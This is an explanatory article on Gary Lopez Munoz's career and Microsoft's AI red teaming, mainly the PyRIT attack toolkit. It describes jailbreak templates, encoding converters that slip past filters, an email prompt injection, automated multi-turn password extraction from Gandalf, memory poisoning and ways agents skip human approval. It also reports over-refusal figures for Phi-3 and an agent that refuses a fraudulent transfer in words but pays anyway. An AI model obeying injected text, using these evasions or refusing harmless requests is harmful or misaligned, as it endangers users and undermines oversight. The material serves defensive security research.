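# Gary D. Lopez Munoz: career and work on AI red teaming at Microsoft

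## From industrial security to Microsoft's AI Red Team

Gary D. Lopez Munoz, who usually appears as Gary Lopez, is a security researcher and former member of the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI models and products before release so that developers can fix the flaws it finds. Microsoft credits him with creating PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for automating attacks on generative AI systems. Before Microsoft, he worked on the security of industrial systems at the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, and afterwards he founded his own company, Tinycode.

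Lopez's career is interesting mainly for its timing. In 2021 one engineer at Microsoft could write a tool for attacking AI models for his own job and be surprised that anyone else wanted it. By August 2023 Microsoft had committed to independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment. Lopez probably joined near the start of that change.

Most public information about Lopez Munoz comes from speaker biographies on conference websites, which speakers commonly supply themselves. These biographies list his employers, job titles and fields of work, but include almost no dates and no results.

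### Red teaming and generative AI

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises. The blue team defended and the red team played the outside force trying to get in, as host Natalia Godyla explained in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 episode of Microsoft's podcast Security Unlocked. Companies adopted the idea to test their computer networks. A company's red team might send staff a fake login page, enter the network with a stolen password, and see how far it gets before anyone notices.

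AI red teaming applies the same approach to AI systems, but it covers more, because harmful output counts as a failure alongside security flaws. A tester of ordinary software looks for ways to, say, read someone else's data or run code on a machine without permission. A chatbot may resist all such attacks and still produce hate speech, encourage self-harm or state falsehoods with confidence. Failures can also happen without an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), which Lopez co-authored, describes a team that plays the adversary in some tests and, in others, an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

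Generative models also give different answers to the same input, whereas the same attack run twice on ordinary software will usually have the same result. The software around the model may call different plug-ins from one run to the next, and a small change of wording can change the outcome, so one refusal is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose that a prompt gets past the safeguards one time in fifty, and that each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it once has a 2 per cent chance of seeing the failure. With fifty attempts the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, and it takes about 150 attempts to reach 95 per cent. The same failure will occur every day in a product with millions of users.

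The designs of these systems vary widely as well. Some are chat windows in a browser, and others are assistants inside an email program. Some accept images or speech, and some can search the web or run code. To check for violent content alone, a tester has to try several strategies, several times each, for each kind of input. The model and the product around it also need separate tests. Specialists first tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's AI search assistant, Bing Chat. Dozens of Microsoft experts then spent hundreds of hours looking for failures in the whole search experience before the company released Bing Chat in February 2023.

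Much of this testing consists of attempting jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which the attacker asks the model to answer every question twice, first as an AI that shares human values and then as one that does not. The attacker hopes the second answer will contain the forbidden material.

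In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, they get the link from a tool they trust. The attack works because language models are often bad at distinguishing their developers' instructions from the data they process.

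### Booz Allen Hamilton

Before joining Microsoft, Lopez developed tools for reverse engineering and malware analysis at Booz Allen Hamilton to reduce vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, according to Black Hat's *Gary Lopez*, the biography for his course at the August 2024 security conference. The RSA Conference's *Gary Lopez*, for a March 2026 session, says he found and fixed zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a product's maker. Neither biography gives dates, clients or specific flaws for this work.

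The targets were industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power stations and factories. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) lets operators monitor and control equipment spread over long distances, such as a pipeline or power grid. A DCS (distributed control system) usually runs a single site, such as a refinery, through many linked controllers. An attacker who gets into either can stop or damage machinery.

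Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from the finished product alone. Programmers write human-readable code, which a compiler turns into machine code for a particular processor. Industrial equipment can make reverse engineering hard. In the abstract of *Reversing Rockwell* (2023), a lecture at Louisiana State University, Jimmy Wylie of the industrial security company Dragos called his company lucky with TRISIS, malware for Triconex safety controllers that it discovered in 2017. Programs for those controllers were in machine code for the PowerPC, a well-known processor type, so standard tools could read them. Equipment from other manufacturers does not always allow this, which may be why a job like Lopez's involved building tools as well as using them.

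Malware analysts apply the same craft to malicious software, taking a specimen apart to learn what it does and how to detect it. In the abstract of an earlier lecture, LSU's *Dissecting Industrial Control System Malware* (2019), Wylie counted TRISIS as only the fifth known piece of malware made for industrial control systems, after Stuxnet and three others. It was the first aimed at safety instrumented systems, the equipment that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. Analysing it required reverse engineering both hardware and software.

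Ideally, researchers look for zero-day vulnerabilities before any attack occurs. They study a device's software, or feed it malformed input until something breaks, then work out whether an attacker could exploit the failure and tell the manufacturer privately. Microsoft's *BadAlloc* (2021) is one example of such work, though nothing connects Lopez with it. Section 52, a research group at the company, found flaws in the standard functions that programs call to reserve memory. An attacker could use the flaws to crash a device or run malicious code on it. Because many products share these functions, the flaws accounted for more than 25 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and potentially affected medical devices, consumer gadgets and industrial control systems.

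Much of this carries over to AI. Will Pearce, who led AI red teaming in Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group in 2021, had previously attacked ordinary networks. He told Security Unlocked that many of his old skills transferred directly, since a model is still a file on a server and often sits behind a website like any other software. The reverse engineer's habit of working out a closed system from its behaviour is useful too. Before joining Microsoft, Pearce had helped attack a spam filter that leaked its score for each message in the email's header. The attackers sent a large public collection of emails from the company Enron through the filter, recorded the scores and trained their own model to imitate it. They used that model to work out which words the filter treated as good and which as bad.

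Pearce had to learn how machine learning algorithms work and how to alter an input to get a chosen output, and he relied on the data scientists in his team for the deeper parts. A disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, is of little help with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Repairs also differ, because a programmer can remove a flaw by correcting a faulty memory function. For failures in AI systems, Microsoft recommended in 2023 using several partial defences at once, including classifiers that flag harmful content, changes to the model's standing instructions and limits on how far a conversation can drift. Experience with control systems also does not prepare someone to decide whether an answer amounts to hate speech.

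The only education on record for Lopez is graduate study at Georgetown University. In August 2024, Black Hat listed him as a student in the university's Applied Intelligence programme, focusing on cyber intelligence, which means collecting and analysing information about who attacks computer systems and how. The biographies include no first degree and no confirmation that he completed the Georgetown one.

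### The AI Red Team before PyRIT

Microsoft's accounts of when its AI red teaming began differ slightly. Bullwinkel and colleagues date the team's official start to 2018 and trace it to red teams the company already had. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also gives 2018 in a column for SC Media. But when it announced PyRIT, Microsoft dated its investments in AI red teaming from 2019. Both dates can be right if the team took some months to get going, and either way it was well established when Lopez arrived.

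In its early years the team looked for conventional security holes and attacked older kinds of machine learning models. Many of these are classifiers, which take an input and return a label or a score, such as "spam" or "not spam". The usual attack on a classifier is evasion, in which the attacker alters the input until the model gives the wrong label. Pearce described a test involving expense claims, where someone changes a 20-dollar receipt to read 30 dollars to see whether the model accepts it.

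Pearce wrote Counterfit for this sort of work. He had been using a separate script for each attack, found that this did not scale, and wrapped the scripts in a single command-line program. Counterfit took its attack algorithms from existing libraries, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and could run them against models that handled text, images or other data. It also logged the attacks so engineers could study how a model had failed. Microsoft released it as open source on 3 May 2021 and reported that 25 of the 28 organisations it had surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. A later Microsoft post gives the release year as 2020, which is probably a mistake, although Pearce may well have begun writing the tool that year. In December 2021, with *Best practices for AI security risk management*, Microsoft updated Counterfit and added a framework for auditing the security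 of AI systems.

In 2021, Pearce thought attackers were not yet paying much attention to machine learning. The team turned to generative AI in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counterfit did not meet the new need because, as Microsoft explained, the underlying principles and the threats had changed. A program can immediately check whether an attack has changed a classifier's label, but when a generative model returns a paragraph or a picture, someone has to judge whether the content is harmful. The team went back to writing one-off scripts, as Pearce had done, and PyRIT grew out of them.

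### Job titles and the date of joining

The earliest known dated record of Lopez at Microsoft is from August 2023, when Microsoft named "Gary Lopez Munoz" among five contributors to a post about the AI Red Team. Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT on 22 February 2024. Lopez's job titles come from conference and course pages, some of them undated. NDC Manchester's *Gary Lopez*, a biography for a software conference, has no date, but the same text accompanies NDC Conferences' *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, a workshop description. That version must be later than August 2024 because the description mentions an earlier presentation at Black Hat that year. Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, the page of an online course, is also undated. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025), a course certificate, places Lopez in the team on particular days.

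| Date | Title or role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Contributor to a post on the AI Red Team | Microsoft |
| February 2024 | Creator of PyRIT | Microsoft |
| August 2024 | Security researcher | Black Hat |
| After August 2024 | Senior Security Researcher; also "Senior Red Teamer" | NDC Conferences |
| Undated | Senior Security Researcher | Informa Connect |
| 1–2 April 2025 | Course instructor, Microsoft AI Red Team | Black Hat |
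| By March 2026 | Founder of Tinycode; previously Principal Offensive AI Scientist at Microsoft | RSA Conference |

Black Hat wrote "security researcher" in lower case in the middle of a sentence, which may simply describe his work, so the change to "Senior Security Researcher" may not have been a promotion. The change to "Principal" probably was a promotion, since that is normally a grade above "Senior" at Microsoft, and it came at some point between August 2024 and his departure.

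No source gives the date he joined Microsoft, but according to his RSA Conference biography he spent four years there. He was still in the AI Red Team on 2 April 2025, according to the Black Hat certificate, and was running Tinycode by the RSA session on 23 March 2026. He therefore seems to have left between those dates, so he probably joined between April 2021 and March 2022. If he left towards the end of that period, he joined in late 2021 or early 2022, some months after the release of Counterfit and around the time the team began work on generative systems. "Four years" may be a round figure, in which case the range could be several months wider at either end.

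It is unknown whether he went straight to the AI Red Team. The four years cover his time at Microsoft as a whole, and no known account describes how he came to the team or whether he held an earlier post at the company. The August 2023 credit comes more than a year after he probably arrived at Microsoft. He was on the team before that credit if he wrote any of the 2022 scripts himself. This is likely because he is credited as PyRIT's creator, but Microsoft has not said who wrote the scripts.

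## Building PyRIT

PyRIT automates the most repetitive part of AI red teaming, which is sending many attacks to a system, many times, and checking every reply. Suppose a tester needs separate tests for ten categories of harm, such as hate speech or help with phishing. The tester has 50 prompts for each category, sends each prompt in five wordings, and repeats each wording five times because the answers vary. This produces 12,500 replies, which would take about 104 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

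When Microsoft announced PyRIT, it said its AI Red Team had used the tool to test one of its Copilot assistants. The team picked a harm category, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies, all in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft did not report how many failures the team found or how often the automated scores were right, so the example is evidence only of speed.

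### From scripts to a public release

The team turned its one-off scripts of 2022 into a toolkit by adding features as it tested different products. The code had a public repository shortly before the February 2024 announcement. The open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates it to 12 December 2023 in its entry *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*. Microsoft published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

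The first PyRIT package left out the datasets that its own examples needed, so the developers issued a second one to add them, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*. The AI Red Team kept developing PyRIT while testing Microsoft products, and by October 2024 it had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations.

Anyone can download PyRIT, including people who want to attack systems without permission. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful tools can do more damage and that PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically. But the jailbreaks in the first release were already public and well known, so defenders probably gained more than attackers did from having them in one place.

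### The six components

Lopez Munoz and colleagues divide PyRIT into six components in their October 2024 paper. The February announcement listed five "interfaces", which mostly match.

| Component in the paper | What it does | Interface in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Supply attack prompts and templates | Datasets |
| Converters | Rewrite or disguise a prompt | None |
| Targets | Send a prompt to a system and return the reply | Targets |
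| Scorers | Assess the reply | Scoring engine |
| Memory | Records every exchange | Memory |
| Orchestrators | Combine the other parts into an attack | Attack strategies |

The differences reflect changes the developers made to the code soon after the announcement. In version 0.1.2, they replaced a program called RedTeamingBot with orchestrators and based every attack on orchestrators, converters and targets.

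A dataset can hold complete prompts or templates. A template is a known jailbreak with a gap where PyRIT inserts a request, so PyRIT can use the same template for every harm category.

Converters change the prompt before PyRIT sends it. Some swap letters for digits or encode the text in Morse code. Others use a language model to translate the prompt, rephrase it or change its tone, and a few turn it into speech or place it in an image. A filter that checks for forbidden words may miss them in these forms, but the model behind it may still interpret the request correctly.

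The target is usually the system under test, but the same component connects PyRIT to the models that write attacks and score replies. It can also deliver text to an email inbox or a website, so testers can plant a prompt injection where an AI assistant will read it.

A scorer can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model. If it is a language model, PyRIT sends it the reply with a question, such as whether the reply contains hate speech. The answer can be true or false, a rating on a scale, or a category. Scorers can also detect refusals, which helps a tester see where a model's safeguards are working.

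Memory keeps each prompt both before and after conversion. Otherwise, a tester reading the records later might find a prompt in Morse code and have no easy way to tell what it said in plain text. Testers can also export the conversations and share them with the developers fixing the failures.

Because the components are separate, testers can combine them freely. Twenty templates, ten converters and five targets make 1,000 combinations, and a new converter works immediately with all the existing templates.

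### An automated attack on Gandalf

The simplest orchestrators run single-turn attacks, sending a batch of prompts and scoring each reply separately. In a multi-turn attack, a language model plays the attacker and writes each new message in response to the last reply.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera. The player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. The game has ten levels, and the later ones have stronger defences, such as stricter instructions to the chatbot, lists of blocked words, and filters on input and output.

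The researchers made Gandalf the target and OpenAI's GPT-4o the attacker. They wrote a description of the objective for GPT-4o and set up a scorer to check for a password. The attack then works like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the objective to GPT-4o, which writes an opening message.
2. PyRIT applies any converters that the tester has chosen.
3. PyRIT sends the message to Gandalf and stores both the message and the reply in memory.
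4. The scorer returns "true" if the reply appears to contain a password and "false" if it does not, with a short explanation.
5. If the score is "true", the attack ends. If it is "false", GPT-4o receives the conversation so far and writes another message, and the process repeats from step 2.

In one run at level 1, GPT-4o began with general questions about password security. The scorer returned "false" for Gandalf's first two replies, and Gandalf revealed a password at the end of its third. In another run, the objective included the researchers' advice on how to approach Gandalf, and one message was enough to get a password.

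PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4, the four easiest of ten. This shows that a language model can carry out and adjust an attack without a person writing the messages, but it is weak evidence of how PyRIT would perform against a well-defended product. The researchers did not report a success rate over repeated attempts or compare PyRIT with human players, and some of its success was due to the people who wrote the advice.

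Gandalf also keeps no record of earlier messages, so it could not detect a pattern of probing as GPT-4o learned from its failures. But GPT-4o could not use Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn attack that leads a chatbot gradually from harmless questions to forbidden ones, because Gandalf would not remember the earlier questions.

The published conversations also contain some doubtful scores. In the three-message run, Gandalf's reply gives the password as COLOLOCO, possibly a misprint in the paper. The correct password was COCOLOCO, but the scorer still returned "true". In a run at level 2, Gandalf listed the letters P, O, T, E, N, I, A and L, leaving out the second T of POTENTIAL, and the scorer again returned "true". A person could easily guess the word from those letters, so the attack had succeeded in practice, but the scorer had checked only whether the reply seemed to contain a password,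 not whether it was the right one.

### Who built PyRIT

Microsoft's announcement includes the line "Project created by Gary Lopez". It lists Richard Lundeen, Roman Lutz, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich under "Engineering", and another 27 people under "Broader involvement".

Lopez is also the first of the paper's 20 authors. The version in the proceedings of CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for information security, marks him as the corresponding author. The first author is usually the person who contributed most, but the paper includes no statement of who did what, and the contact address is the team's shared mailbox.

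The public code history looks quite different. A count by Ecosyste.ms from 2025 covers 608 commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 75 contributors:

| Contributor | Commits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Lundeen | 164 | 27% |
| Roman Lutz | 100 | 16% |
| Nina Chikanov | 45 | 7% |
| Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda | 44 | 7% |
| "Gary" | 7 | 1% |

"Gary" is almost certainly Lopez, since no other Gary appears in the announcement or among the paper's authors. The release notes credit "dlmgary", an account that seems to be his, with significant features including an early version of Crescendo, a question-answering benchmark, and an implementation of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising a jailbreak in response to the target's replies.

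Commit counts are a crude measure, because one commit might correct a typo and another might add a whole attack. This count also starts with the public repository, so it omits everything the team wrote between 2022 and late 2023, when Lopez probably did most of the work that earned him the title of creator. The documents support calling Lopez the originator of PyRIT but not its sole author, since Lundeen and Lutz made the most changes to the public version.

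### Comparison with garak

When Microsoft announced PyRIT, it acknowledged garak, an earlier open-source tool, developed by NVIDIA, that probes language models for vulnerabilities in a structured way. In 2024, Lopez Munoz and PyRIT's other developers argued that PyRIT was broader because it supported multi-turn attacks, worked with images and audio as well as text, and could test models in languages other than English.

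*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) emphasises that an operator has to configure and run both tools. It proposes an AI agent instead. The operator describes the objective in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attack, runs it and writes the report. The agent runs in software from the company Dreadnode, so this comparison is not neutral either.

The tools have also become more alike. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, part of the project's documentation, lists a family of ready-made tests, named after garak, that check whether encoded prompts get past a model's safeguards.

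### Limits

PyRIT was originally a library for people who could program in Python. The most detailed outside assessment is *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on AI security. The evaluators praised PyRIT's flexibility but found it hard for beginners to learn, with little built-in reporting.

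The developers have since made some of this easier. A user can now run a standard set of tests with one command, or use CoPyRIT, a graphical interface that works in a web browser. According to the project's website, one way of installing PyRIT requires no Python setup. But someone still has to decide what to test and interpret the results.

Choosing an attacker model is another difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance pointed out that many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so users have to find one that will. Microsoft's team can use uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Most outsiders presumably cannot, so they may get weaker attacks from the same software.

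Scoring errors matter more as the number of prompts grows. Suppose PyRIT collects 5,000 replies, 50 of them harmful. A scorer that catches all 50 but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless replies will produce 99 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. A scorer that misses harmful replies is worse, because people may never look at them. PyRIT has let people score replies themselves since version 0.3.0, which also included changes to reduce false positives. But human review brings back some of the work that automation was meant to remove. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies not to let PyRIT's scores block a software release automatically.

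Microsoft has said from the start that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming. Its team uses automation for routine tasks and to find areas for a person to investigate. Automated attacks cover known kinds of failure well, but testers still need to probe by hand to find problems that nobody has thought to put in a dataset.

The Cloud Security Alliance was mainly interested in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Its evaluators found that PyRIT could test how the language model inside an agent responded to pressure, such as an attacker claiming to have administrator rights. PyRIT could not observe what the agent did. For example, if an agent refused a fraudulent transfer in its reply but made the payment anyway, a scorer that reads only the reply would record that the safeguards had worked. PyRIT also had no built-in way to test several agents working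 together.

Parts of this evaluation may have been out of date when it appeared in June 2026. Its sample code uses a scorer name that PyRIT's developers had dropped by version 0.2.0, in 2024. It also describes built-in support for AI services as limited mainly to OpenAI and Azure, but PyRIT's page on the Python Package Index now lists more than a dozen, including Anthropic, Google and Amazon. PyRIT can now operate a web application through a browser, but the problem with agents is more basic, since a tester generally needs records from the agent itself to know which tools it has used.

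### PyRIT in late 2026

PyRIT is now also part of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's commercial platform for building AI applications. Microsoft confirmed the integration in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, published on 4 April 2025. The AI Red Teaming Agent sends attacks to a customer's model or application, scores the replies and produces a report. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed.

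At launch, the agent tested for harmful content using single-turn attacks, which it grouped into easy, moderate and difficult. In November 2025, Microsoft extended the agent to agentic systems while it was still in public preview (Microsoft, 2025).

The toolkit has changed a great deal since the 2024 paper. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers rewrote large parts of it for version 0.10.0 to give attacks a clearer structure. Microsoft's *User Guide* now describes "attacks" where the paper described orchestrators. Rubinlake dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and warns that the release removed support for older code, so existing users have to adapt their scripts. The latest release as of 4 December 2026 was version 1.2.1.

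Use of PyRIT has grown steadily. The project had about 1,500 stars on GitHub in July 2024, and Rubinlake reported about 4,500 in autumn 2026, along with around 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September. Neither figure measures the number of users, because stars are bookmarks and downloads include automatic installations. Other organizations' work with PyRIT is more direct evidence of adoption. In NCC Group's *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, a tester at the security company describes using PyRIT and contributing code that makes it easier to inspect the traffic between PyRIT and the attacker model. A partnership with Stanford University added two attacks from the research literature, and the software company Databricks includes PyRIT in its collection of AI security tools.

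Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors now maintain PyRIT. Roman Lutz is an engineer who builds the team's open-source tools, especially PyRIT, according to the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Lopez left Microsoft before version 1.0.0 came out. The project used to ask researchers to cite the 2024 paper, which lists Lopez as first author, but now asks them to cite a newer one, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*.

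## Testing Microsoft's models with colleagues

The best-documented operation Lopez took part in is the testing of Phi-3, a family of language models that Microsoft released in April 2024. The smallest can run on a phone. The AI Red Team spent six weeks preparing attacks and trying them on successive versions of the models, some of which accepted images as well as text.

### The Phi-3 operation

Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how the red team and the models' developers worked together in a "break-fix" cycle:

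1. The developers collect examples of how the model should respond to harmful requests. Some come from public datasets, and the developers prepare others to deal with failures that the red team has reported.
2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones. In one stage it learns to imitate good answers. In another it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.
3. They run standard safety tests on several versions and choose the best as release candidates.
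4. The AI Red Team attacks the release candidates.
5. The developers use the results to identify the remaining weaknesses, and the cycle starts again.

The red team worked independently of the developers. It based its harm categories on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and these did not always match the categories in the training data. Otherwise, the models might have passed because the tests resembled their training. The 15 categories included hate speech, phishing, false information about elections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

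For the text models, the team imagined two kinds of attacker. A "low-skilled adversary" is an ordinary chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content, and an "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the safeguards.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Direct requests in English | Conversations run by GPT-4 through PyRIT |
| Intermediate adversary | The same requests, encoded or placed inside public jailbreaks | Getting the model to answer "yes" several times before the real request, or escalating gradually, as in Crescendo |

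People carried out the intermediate multi-turn attacks by hand. For the single-turn tests, PyRIT scored the replies using separate instructions for each harm category, and red teamers checked the scores and corrected mistakes. According to Lopez Munoz and colleagues, the operation used more than a thousand prompts. The team chose its two attackers to reflect the most common ways of getting harmful content from a model, so the tests show little about what an expert with plenty of time could do.

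To measure the effect of the whole cycle, the developers ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds. Harmful replies fell by 75 per cent on average. Lopez Munoz and colleagues reported a large decrease in all 15 categories, and their chart for the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, includes seven of them.

Both groups of authors warn that the percentages in the chart are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to elicit harm. If a model gave harmful replies to 10 per cent of these prompts, ordinary users would see such replies far less often. The fall of 75 per cent is more informative, since it is based on replies to the same prompts. But it may overstate how well the models would resist new attacks. The developers had trained the models to fix failures the red team had found, and they did not report whether they had kept the test prompts out of the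 training data.

Safety training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The developers measured this with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (earlier Microsoft model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
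| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Haider and colleagues attribute this to a well-known trade-off between being helpful and being harmless, and describe Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium. That seems generous to Phi-3-medium, because Llama 3 refused more of the harmful prompts but only 6 of the harmless ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium. Much of Phi-3-medium's over-refusal was therefore avoidable.

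Some weaknesses also remained in the next generation, Phi-3.5, which Microsoft announced in August 2024. The red team had fluent speakers test one version in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

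### The people he worked with

Haider and colleagues credit 17 members of the AI Red Team, including Lopez, but don't specify who did what. Several of the others appear repeatedly in Lopez's published work.

Amanda Minnich is a researcher who also takes part in operations. She contributed to Phi-3 and to all of Lopez's known papers at Microsoft, including the PyRIT paper, on which she was second author. She later taught courses with him. Tori Westerhoff, a principal director on the team, leads operations. She appeared on the Microsoft Research podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* to discuss how the team finds vulnerabilities in AI products.

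Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, wrote the 2021 post announcing Will Pearce's tool Counterfit. In 2020 the team worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The catalogue became MITRE ATLAS, which is now a standard reference.

Roman Lutz and Richard Lundeen did much of the engineering on PyRIT. Lutz had previously worked on responsible AI, helping to develop Microsoft's Responsible AI Dashboard and Fairlearn, a toolkit for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems, according to his speaker biography for the conference talk *Red Teaming AI* (Lutz, 2025). Little is public about Lundeen's work outside PyRIT.

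### Lessons from 100 products

In January 2025, Lopez and more than twenty colleagues published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, with Blake Bullwinkel as first author. The paper does not credit any of its views or sections to Lopez alone.

The paper draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024, covering over 100 models, applications, plug-ins and Copilot assistants. The PyRIT paper's figure from the same month, more than 100 operations, is probably the number of products.

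Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start by considering what a system can do and where people will use it. A more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways, because it may decode an encoded harmful request that a weaker model cannot. The same failure matters more in a medical assistant than in a tool for writing stories.

They also argue that simple attacks are often enough. Academic researchers often use a model's internal numbers to calculate the most effective input, but real attackers usually can't see those numbers. In one test, a model refused malicious instructions sent as text but complied when the team wrote them on top of a picture.

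Old security flaws also matter, and a tester who only sends prompts to the language model can miss them. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could upload a specially made file and reach Microsoft's internal network through the application.

Lopez Munoz and his colleagues support automation because of its scale, but they think people are still essential for three kinds of judgement. Language models can recognise hate speech fairly well but are less reliable at assessing answers about medicine, cybersecurity or CBRN weapons, so experts have to read those. Testing in other languages requires people who know the culture as well as the language. People also have to judge, for example, whether a chatbot has responded well to a user in distress.

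The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the team's own experience and a few case studies. The team did not compare what people and automated tools found when testing the same product. By contrast, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* proposes letting an AI agent choose the attacks so that people can concentrate on the system being tested.

### Agents and computer use

Lopez's later papers are about AI agents. An agent can do damage directly by sending emails, changing files or spending money, while a chatbot's harmful reply does damage only if someone reads it or acts on it.

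In April 2025 the AI Red Team published a taxonomy of how AI agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) names Pete Bryan as leader of the work and Lopez as one of many contributors. The team drew up a list of failures from its own tests, revised it with other groups at Microsoft, and interviewed outside agent developers. It separated failures that are new to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from known problems that agents make worse, such as bias.

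The team considered memory poisoning particularly dangerous. For example, an agent might read an email containing a hidden instruction to forward invoices to a certain address. If the agent saves that instruction in its memory, it may forward the invoices weeks later, when the user asks about something else. The team recommended requiring an outside check before an agent can store anything, and limiting which parts of the system can use the agent's memory.

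Lopez was also the fourth of ten authors of a study of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would. The agent takes a screenshot, works out what to do, clicks or types, and then looks at the result. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, identified seven classes of risk in this process. Three of them show how the attacks differ from those on a chatbot:

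- **Deceptive screens.** A web page can change between the screenshot and the click, so the agent presses a different button from the one it chose. A page can also cover a real button with a false one.
- **Chains of harmless steps.** Downloading a file, saving it and opening a developer tool may each look innocent. Together they can let an attacker run code on the machine.
- **Skipped confirmation.** Many agents are supposed to ask the user before doing anything risky. An attacker can mislead the agent into treating a risky action as routine, so it never asks.

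Jones and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's Operator but found similar weaknesses in several other agents. They concluded that the weaknesses come from a design the agents share rather than from any one company's model. For example, the agents do not reliably keep track of where an instruction came from. The conclusion is plausible, but readers can't check all the evidence because the details of the other systems are confidential.

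Later tests supported the concern about confirmation. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on 12 months of attacks on agents already in use. Red teamers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Some users received so many approval requests that they stopped reading them, and some attacks split a dangerous action into steps too small to seem worth checking. In several tests, the attack needed no action from the user after they started the agent. Red teamers often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning. Microsoft did not publish success rates or the number of systems tested.

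The update added seven types of failure, including visual attacks on computer-use agents, which the 2025 taxonomy had not covered separately. It has no list of contributors. Lopez had left Microsoft before it appeared in June 2026, but he may have taken part in some of the earlier tests.

### Catastrophic risks

According to his 2026 RSA Conference biography, Lopez helped lead dozens of operations at Microsoft and led work on catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological threats.

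Testers in this field try to measure "uplift", or how much more someone can do with a model than without it. A model gives little uplift by repeating a textbook but may give a lot by finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Uplift also depends on the user, since a novice may need a complete plan while an expert needs help with a single step.

Public documents confirm that the AI Red Team did this kind of work. CBRN weapons were one of the 15 categories for Phi-3, though neither paper on the operation discusses the results for that category. In 2025 the team tested a version of GPT-5 for OpenAI. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5*, describes several weeks of tests by more than 70 Microsoft experts, who also used PyRIT to run almost a million adversarial conversations. They covered 18 harm areas, including CBRN uplift for novices and experts. The team judged the model safer than OpenAI's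 earlier o3 in the group of risks that included CBRN, but OpenAI did not publish a separate Microsoft result for CBRN or name the testers.

Lopez Munoz seems to have added a question-answering benchmark to PyRIT, which is his closest link to work on dangerous knowledge in models. In their list of PyRIT's features, he and his colleagues cite WMDP in connection with benchmarks. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used to test whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He therefore probably built a tool for measuring such knowledge, which is a much smaller role than leading a programme of work on it.

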